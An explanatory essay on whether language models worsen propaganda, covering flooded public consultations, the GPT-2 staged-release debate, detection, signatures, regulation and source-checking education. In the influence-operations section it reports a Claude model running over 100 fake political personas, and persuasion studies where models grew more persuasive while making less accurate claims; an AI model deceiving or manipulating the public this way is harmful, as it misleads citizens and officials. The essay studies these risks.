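Sceptics think the real obstacle for propagandists is finding an audience. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that a larger supply of misinformation wouldn't make people read more of it, because people have limited attention, most get their news from established sources, and falsehoods were already plentiful before language models.

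The FCC case partly supports them. The broadband campaign spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million comments, about 49 cents each. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details, which were supposed to supply the names of real supporters. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, one company copied the details of about 1.4 million people from stolen records dumped online. GPT-2 could have written better comments for this campaign, but it could not have produced 1.4 million real names and addresses. The Californian teenager submitted 7.7 million comments without a language model.

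States had also found ways to produce text in bulk. DiResta, who spoke at the centre's 2019 workshop, wrote in an Atlantic essay quoted by Election Law Blog that in 2004 China began paying people to post pro-government comments, and that by 2016 they were writing an estimated 450 million a year.

Thomas's own examples of disinformation fit the sceptics' argument well. In 2016 a Facebook page called Heart of Texas told people to come armed to a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, while another page organised a counter-protest. Russian operatives ran both pages, but the people who turned up were real protesters. A later Russian operation in six African countries posed as local news, hired local reporters, and filled much of its output with sport, culture and weather. Thomas used these cases to teach that disinformation is usually a campaign rather than a single false post. Both operations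 needed followers who trusted them, and the African one put a lot of effort into earning that trust, so fluent text would have helped with only some of the work.

Language models could still make propaganda cheaper to write. Musser, one of the Georgetown researchers, estimated in 2023 that a language model starts to save a propagandist money once about a quarter of its output is usable, because a person can discard a bad draft faster than write a good one. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%, but it would not reduce the costs of accounts, names and audiences.

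The sceptics' case is also stronger for social media, where a propagandist needs readers, than for public consultations. The government already provides a way to reply to a consultation, and someone who floods it needs only an official who counts the replies.

### Flooded consultations since 2023

People have recently flooded public consultations, though often without needing a language model. In 2023 the British government received 118,756 responses to a consultation on its plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping. The health department identified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), four out of five valid responses supported restrictions, so the bots had reversed the apparent balance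 of opinion.

The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but a very simple program could have sent the responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. The responses were also easy to spot, and the department excluded them and went ahead with the ban. Bot Mutiny could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

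Until September 2026, it was even easier to inflate the count on regulations.gov, the main US website for public comments. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question about how many people a comment represents.

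A dispute in California comes closer to Thomas's warning. In June 2025 the air quality authority for the Los Angeles region voted on a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 emails opposed this plan, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the plan seven to five. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff tried to verify a small sample of the senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

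The evidence does not fully support the headline, because nobody has established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick sells a tool that helps people write individual letters, and its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. Three denials are too few to show what share of the emails was fake, and the authority drew no firm conclusion. The board had other reasons to hesitate, since almost 40 local governments opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In March 2026 state politicians asked for an investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.

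The case also shows that genuine and manufactured support have become hard to separate. If a real person agrees with a campaign and clicks a button to send a letter that a model wrote, the opinion is genuine, but the person has put in much less effort than it appears. Officials who treat each letter as a sign of strong feeling will overestimate how much people care, even when every name is real.

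### Influence operations and their reach

Propagandists use language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. The operations were linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. OpenAI found no sign that using the models had meaningfully increased their audience. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Claude wrote for these accounts and decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their material went viral.

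The Anthropic case weakens the argument that producing text is only a small part of propaganda, because a model also handled some of the distribution. Neither report establishes how common such operations are. Each company sees only what happens on its own models and reports only what it catches, so an operation that runs an open model on its own computers would not appear in either report.

In a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and colleagues studied a propaganda operation from the outside, a website with ties to Russia that had begun using OpenAI's technology to rewrite articles from other outlets. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is the clearest confirmation of the economic part of Thomas's warning, because a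 working propaganda outlet used a language model to publish more without becoming less persuasive. The survey could not establish how many people chose to read the site or whether it changed their minds.

### Effects on beliefs

The best evidence that language models can change political views comes from conversations, a use that Thomas's examples did not cover. In Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

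Hause Lin and colleagues published a related study in Nature that month, on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That shift is small, but larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

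These results count against the view that political attitudes hardly change, which the immigration experiment with GPT-2 had seemed to support. They also suggest that Thomas, in describing a forum full of fake comments, may have missed the more persuasive use of language models, a long exchange with one person. But the participants had signed up for a study and stayed to talk. A campaign would have to get voters to stay and talk without paying them, and those most worth persuading are often the least interested in politics.

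## What should be done: withholding models, regulation, verification or education

The earliest remedy for machine-written propaganda was to withhold the model. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and fill social media with fake or abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build the same kind of model, and hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss what to publish.

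In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release", meaning it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm after each. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The February version had 124 million, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

### Howard's post

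The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) set out to make the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published on the fast.ai site, because nobody seemed to have made a good one. This was despite Howard's earlier warning, quoted in The Verge, that such technology could fill the web with plausible prose and "drown out all other speech".

Many academics had dismissed GPT-2 as an old method on a larger scale. Howard agreed about the method but thought they had missed the point, since the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done. The practical question was how long the secret would last, so Howard estimated what it would cost someone else to train the model:

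1. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) one month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 GPUs for a month.
2. Amazon rented out a server with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month.
3. Ten servers would therefore cost roughly $50,000.
4. Trial and error might double that, to about $100,000.

Someone in less of a hurry could buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and wait ten months.

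Howard thought the delay was good because it would give everyone else at least a couple of months to prepare. Computer security has a similar custom of warning those affected by a flaw before publishing its details. An attack that comes without such warning is a "zero-day", and Howard did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as normal.

A foreign government, which Howard thought the most likely abuser, could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not raise that much. Howard was sure that people would use the model maliciously whether or not OpenAI released it. Releasing it would make this happen sooner, but withholding it would leave the public with fewer defences and less understanding. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

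In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published their own version of GPT-2. According to Wired, they used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google had given them free. That was close to Howard's estimate for a single run, but the free credits suggest that money was a lower barrier than Howard feared. Howard had mentioned such credits but given them little weight. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a copy that summer but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

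Training a model of this kind now costs very little. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, reproduced the full GPT-2 for $672 on one rented server in 24 hours. In January 2026 he trained a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of standard tests for about $73, nearly 700 times less than Howard's $50,000. Few propagandists would train their own, since they can download far better models for free.

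### The argument in The Gradient

Two essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, took firmer positions. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it, while knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang therefore wanted the model to be widely known and used, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

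Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient that text is different, because people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words. Someone who learns to distrust photographs can still rely on written accounts, but written accounts have no obvious substitute. Websites could check every user's identity, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trust, which would create echo chambers. Zelikman thought the most likely outcome was accounts that are verified but anonymous, though people might sell them. Zelikman also thought OpenAI's decision to withhold its model would give lawmakers time to act, but expected someone to copy the model within months and conceded that governments and large companies could build their own.

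Zelikman's argument about text was the stronger one. The fake net neutrality comments could work even if nobody believed any particular comment, so sceptical readers would not have stopped them. Officials who know that comments can be fake still have to work out which ones are.

### What staged release achieved

OpenAI explained the full release in a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The researchers had monitored public forums where people plan disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers found no large-scale misuse and only a few explicit plans.

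This was reassuring about amateurs but much less so about governments, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models, and they expected staged release mainly to hold back people with low or moderate skills. OpenAI was therefore conceding something close to Howard's objection.

The nine months did produce research. OpenAI shared the larger models with four institutions, including the groups at Middlebury and Cornell that studied GPT-2 propaganda. Under its agreement, partners had to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing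 access after an unflattering report.

OpenAI went further with GPT-3, keeping the model on its own servers and letting customers use it over the internet. This made withholding more useful because the company could watch for abuse and close accounts, as it did with the five influence operations it reported in 2024.

Withholding a model only works while it stays on its developer's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and that the model leaked 12 days later. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI itself released two in August 2025. The following month, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was very likely running modified copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 instead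 of using a Western company's service, where its account could be closed. Withholding can still keep the best models from propagandists, though they may not need them.

### Digital signatures and labels

Howard had hoped that defenders would use language models to identify machine-written disinformation, but this has worked poorly for text. OpenAI reported in 2019 that its detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. In 2023 it released a tool meant to detect text from many models. That tool caught only 26% of machine-written text, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

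Thomas favoured proving that material is genuine, and in the 2020 lecture described digital signatures as one step towards a solution, citing an article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. To sign a photograph, the camera's software computes a short code from the file and encrypts it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the file, and the two won't match if even one pixel has changed. Thomas was also concerned about truthful people being disbelieved. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had described dissidents and whistleblowers who risked their lives to publish evidence that opponents then called fake.

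A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the contents are true, since a propagandist can sign a false article. But identity was the main problem with the fake comments submitted to the FCC. If each commenter had needed a signature tied to a checked identity, a list of stolen names would have been useless. The requirement would also have made it harder to comment, especially for people without the right documents.

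The alternative is to label what is artificial. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objected that asking AI systems to identify themselves as AI depends on goodwill worldwide. A Russian network running its own copy of Llama, for example, has no reason to label its output.

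Both ideas have advanced for images and video. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition in 2021 that maintains a standard for signed records of how a file was made. Platforms are the weak point. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight of them, and only YouTube told users it was artificial, in a note they had to click to find. A California law will require large platforms to show this information from 2027, but it covers only images, video and audio, not text.

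The European Union's AI Act covers text. It requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and publishers to disclose machine-written text on matters of public interest. The starting date was August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks. Publishers don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is sensible for newspapers, but a propaganda site can claim it too. Text also loses any attached record when someone copies and pastes it, so signatures and labels are least effective for the material that worried Thomas and Howard most.

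### Fines and wider regulation

Thomas believed that large companies respond to money, and supported this by comparing Facebook's actions in Myanmar and Germany. People warned Facebook's executives in 2013, 2014 and 2015 that users in Myanmar were spreading hatred and inciting violence. One told them that the site could play the same role that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Thomas believed that in 2015 Facebook had only four contractors who spoke Burmese. After the genocide in Myanmar had begun, Mark Zuckerberg promised dozens more. Germany passed a law in 2017 with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal hate speech, and Facebook hired 1,200 people in under a year.

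The two cases differ in more than the fine. Germany is a much richer advertising market, and its government could have made trouble for Facebook in other ways. Thomas also told students that the German law was not necessarily one to copy. It covered speech that was already illegal, and most disinformation is legal. Other governments did copy it, and by 2020 the Danish think tank Justitia had counted more than 20 countries with similar laws or proposals, including Russia and Venezuela, where officials could use them against critics.

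Thomas's more general argument came from car safety. Steering columns used to impale drivers in crashes. Manufacturers had no financial reason to fit collapsible columns, even after these had been invented, so it took regulation to make them standard. The comparison is less useful for disinformation than for hazards that everyone recognises, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

According to Thomas's summary, Renée DiResta's talk at the centre's workshop in November 2019 covered proposals on advertising, antitrust and privacy, and how each would affect the balance between privacy, security and free expression. DiResta argued that disinformation involves the whole ecosystem, so rules aimed at one software feature would miss most of the problem, and that policy had to be able to change quickly.

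A law about YouTube's recommendations would affect one step in a rumour's spread. Thomas, drawing on the misinformation expert Claire Wardle, taught that a rumour may start on an anonymous forum, move to private messaging groups, then to conspiracy communities on Reddit or YouTube, and reach mainstream social media before journalists and politicians pick it up. Campaigns can also exploit differences between the platforms' rules.

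The main objection to such regulation is that it can lead platforms to remove legitimate speech. Daphne Keller, who led a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that automated moderation makes mistakes all the time and that laws requiring it would be even more worrying than its voluntary use. A platform that faces a large fine for leaving something up but none for taking it down will tend to remove too much.

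The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what DiResta described. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks across their whole service, including risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. The Commission objected to a misleading "verified" badge that anyone could buy, a poor public record of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted data. Because these grounds did not require officials to decide whether posts were true, the fine avoided much of Keller's objection, but it also did not test whether the law reduces disinformation.

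The American government treated the fine as an attack on American companies and on free speech. Later that month it barred five Europeans from the country, among them Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, and the two leaders of a German group that helps victims of online abuse. American courts have also limited what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it conflicted with federal protections for platforms and the other on free-speech grounds.

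Research on disinformation has suffered too. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked and which Newmark had also funded, faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation from conservatives who accused it of helping to censor them. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding it down and had not renewed DiResta's contract. Stanford denied that it was closing the group and said work on child safety would continue. DiResta is now at Georgetown University, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Disinformation and Online Media Manipulation*. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. The United States now has fewer people who can report what propagandists are doing, which makes it harder for policy to adapt quickly.

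### Wider access to AI skills

Fast.ai existed to teach AI to as many people as possible. In the launch post for the centre, Thomas explained why someone worried about the misuse of AI would do this. The danger, Thomas wrote, was "a homogeneous and exclusive group designing technology that impacts us all". Thomas argued that prestigious companies that hired only people with elite backgrounds were already causing widespread harm, so a broader range of people should be involved, both to share the benefits and to deal with misuse.

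This is a good reply to the view that AI is safe in the hands of experts, but it does not show that wider access is harmless, since some of the people who gain access will have bad intentions. The net neutrality and Medicaid cases illustrate both the benefits and the risks of wider access. Kao exposed the fake comments without working for the FCC, using skills of the kind that fast.ai taught. Weiss flooded Idaho's consultation alone, using a free model, and then withdrew the comments, which someone less scrupulous would not have done.

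The objection to teaching deep learning has weakened since 2019 because anyone can now ask a chatbot for a hundred different letters to a regulator. A would-be propagandist doesn't need a course in the subject, but people who want to audit an algorithm or investigate a disinformation campaign still benefit from one.

### Teaching people to check sources

Thomas recommended Caulfield's methods for ordinary readers. A reader using them leaves an unfamiliar page almost at once, as a professional fact-checker does, and looks for information about it in better sources. Caulfield wanted a check that takes 30 seconds, because nobody will spend half an hour on each post. The methods should also work on machine-written text, since they do not depend on spotting bad prose.

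Trials give moderate support to education. Sam Wineburg and colleagues gave six lessons to students in an American school district and reported in 2022 that they became better at judging websites than similar students who had not had the lessons. Longer training seems to work better. In the Indian state of Bihar, Sumitra Badrinathan found that a single hour of training had no overall effect on adults' ability to identify false stories. A later trial of more than 13,500 teenagers in Bihar, published in 2025, tested several classes spread over a few months. Those who took the classes became better at telling true from false, and the improvement was still there four months later.

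Checking can also backfire. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in Nature in December 2023 that people who searched online to evaluate a false news article became 19% more likely to believe it, apparently because some found other unreliable sites that repeated the story. Language models make it cheaper to create such sites. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that common measures against misinformation, including media-literacy tips, made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. Zhang had counted on the public becoming more sceptical, but that would make it harder for the whistleblowers Thomas worried about to be believed.

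Thomas also wanted to educate the people who build the technology. In one exercise in the lecture, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a team imagines who might want to abuse or weaponise its product and what rewards the design offers them. Chaslot had raised such concerns about watch time at YouTube, with little effect. Thomas accepted that people find it very hard to consider changes that would reduce their profits, and so argued for legislation alongside ethics training.
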